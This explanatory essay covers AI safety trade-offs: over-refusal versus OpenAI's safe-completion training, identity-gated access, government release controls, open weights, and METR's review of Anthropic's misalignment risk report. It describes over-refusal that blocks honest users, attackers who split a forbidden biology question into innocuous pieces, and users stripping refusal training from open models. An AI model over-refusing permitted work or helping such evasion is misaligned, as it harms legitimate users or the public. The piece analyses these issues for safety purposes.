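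A company can reduce the number of dangerous answers by refusing more requests, but this also means refusing more honest users. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described this problem in an October 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic wants its filters to miss almost no request that could help somebody make a biological weapon, so they also block many harmless ones. Biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and competitors point to the restrictions to sell their own products. Amodei, a biologist by training, called this frustrating but said the company would continue.

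### Answering in part

OpenAI's alternative, which Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion, is to judge the model's answer instead of the user's question. The model may give general information but must leave out details that would make a harmful act materially easier. If a user asks how car thieves work, for example, the model can describe well-known methods in broad terms.

During training, one score measures how safe an answer is (s) and another how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is the two multiplied together:

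r = h × s.

Here is how that works for three answers to a risky question, with invented scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General explanation and a safer alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Neither a dangerous answer nor a bare refusal earns much, so the model learns to look for something useful that it can safely say.

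Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5, which they trained this way, with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's answers were safe more often, by 9 percentage points for dual-use requests and 10 for malicious ones. Its mistakes were also less serious. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

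GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so some of this improvement may not come from safe-completion. The researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in training method, and the gains were smaller. The safe-completion model did better on dual-use requests and about as well on the others, though it made slightly more mistakes when people asked outright for help with wrongdoing. On the biological prompts, it was more helpful than the model trained to refuse, but no safer.

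Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's rules, rated 90% of the smaller safe-completion model's answers as safe or nearly safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time. The method therefore seems to make models considerably more useful without making them less safe, but the reviewers still judged one answer in ten unsafe.

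Partial answers carry a different risk, because several harmless pieces may add up to something harmful. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes attackers who break a forbidden question into a series of ordinary ones. A model that would refuse to say how to hide a virus from the immune system may still explain which parts of a virus antibodies recognise. Each answer in the series can pass a safety check on its own. Partial answers can also be inadequate for honest experts, who often need exactly the detail that the model leaves out.

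Other researchers keep the division between answering and refusing but try to improve the refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way of steering a model so that it still refuses, but explains why and suggests an alternative.

### Checking who is asking

Wybitul proposes giving full answers to people who can show who they are. Experts would help the model provider sort sensitive knowledge into categories, each with its own check. In Wybitul's biology example, anyone can ask about the basics, but users have to prove their identity to get laboratory protocols for editing genes, and they need a biosafety certificate to ask about viral surface proteins. An identity check costs less than $2 per person.

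If a company asks for proof only where it would otherwise have refused, honest users lose nothing, because they can still accept the refusal instead of giving proof. Asking for proof where the model used to answer freely burdens honest users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, though that is still a great many for a service with a billion users.

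Nobody has yet tested this proposal as a whole. It could lead the company to trust the wrong person, because a certificate shows that someone has had training but is little evidence of what they intend, and a thief can use a stolen account. The proposal may also exclude good researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates. Because the company has to link sensitive questions to real names, a leak would do more damage.

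In 2026 Anthropic tried a version of this with a whole model. It had its first Mythos-class models in February and judged them too good at finding software flaws to release widely. In April, as Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* describes, it gave Mythos only to cybersecurity firms, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first. According to Amodei, the company made such models generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against their use in attacks. Amodei says that many companies secured their systems in the meantime, and that Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months because of the delay.

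Organisations outside the programme benefited less from the head start, because they had to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in the software they used.

### When governments decide

In 2026 the US government also began to influence who could have a model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* describes how this happened and calls the result a licensing system in practice. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but said that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

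A government can add up the effects of many companies' releases, but people can judge its decisions only if they know what standard it applies. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. If officials allow a model's release, the public learns that it met some standard, but not which harms or users the officials considered.

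### What a download rules out

Most of these safeguards require the developer to keep control of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor regard monitoring as a notable advantage of closed models, which run only on computers the developer controls, because misuse is much easier to recognise from hundreds of messages from one account than from a single request.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can check users' certificates, and an order to withdraw the model would not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Users with some skill can also undo the training that makes the model refuse some requests or answer them only in part.

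The remaining option is to remove the hazard before release, which safety engineers would prefer anyway. Researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models, a method called unlearning. Wybitul reports that unlearning often hides the knowledge instead of removing it, and that removing one ability without damaging others is hard. A developer could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, or withhold the weights of its most capable models.

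Otherwise, protection has to come from outside the model, which works better for some harms than for others. Email scanners catch phishing whichever model wrote it, but a person who appears in a fake intimate image has no such defence. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor cited an assessment that open models added little risk in finding software flaws but a substantial risk of fake intimate images. The assessment of software flaws may no longer hold, since the NCSC reported attacks using cheap open models in November 2026.

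### Checking a published claim

Companies usually say that their safeguards work. Anthropic's policy is to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In its August 2026 report, which covered the period up to 15 July, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February.

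METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined that part of the report and published its review on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

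Anyone who reads only that METR agreed will miss most of this. It helps to set the claim out in its complete form:

| Part of the claim | What Anthropic's claim supplies |
|---|---|
| Harm (H) | Catastrophe caused by misaligned models. Bad medical advice, fraud and deliberate attacks are separate questions. |
| People (P) | In effect everyone, since a catastrophe could reach people who have never used the models |
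| Users (U) | Less important here, because the danger comes from what a model does against its users' wishes |
| Uses (W) | High-stakes settings |
| Conditions (C) | Anthropic's models as they were in July 2026 |
| Standard (S) | "Low" risk, on evidence that an outside reviewer found too weak to rule misalignment out |

The claim is more complete than "Claude is safe", and METR's review adds a good deal to the last row. A parent deciding whether a child should use Claude would learn almost nothing from the claim, because it concerns a different harm.

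McDermid and colleagues describe four arguments a developer can make for a powerful model: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it can be trusted not to cause one, or that a reliable AI adviser says it is safe. METR accepted mainly the first. That argument can be sound, but it no longer holds once a new model is strong enough to cause a catastrophe.

The models are also getting stronger quickly. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as AI models had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the estimate. If limited ability would have kept models safe for another year at the old pace, it would keep them safe for about six months at twice that pace.

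When a model's inability to cause harm is no longer a good argument that it is safe, the case for its safety depends more on safeguards, and readers need to know whether those were working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an admission in the same August document that, for eleven months, the filters Amodei said had cost the company so much were not running on contractors' exchanges with the models. These filters guard against bioweapons misuse rather than misalignment, but the lapse shows why a list of safeguards is weaker evidence than a record of when they were switched on.

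A claim can also have a stated scope, so that readers can tell which new model would make it out of date. The February report's argument about AI that automates research covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion even for those models. An earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, extended its conclusion to future models within a stated scope, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes.

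The August claim covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, nearly five months ago, and the company has released new ones since. Its next report is due by mid-February 2027 under its schedule.
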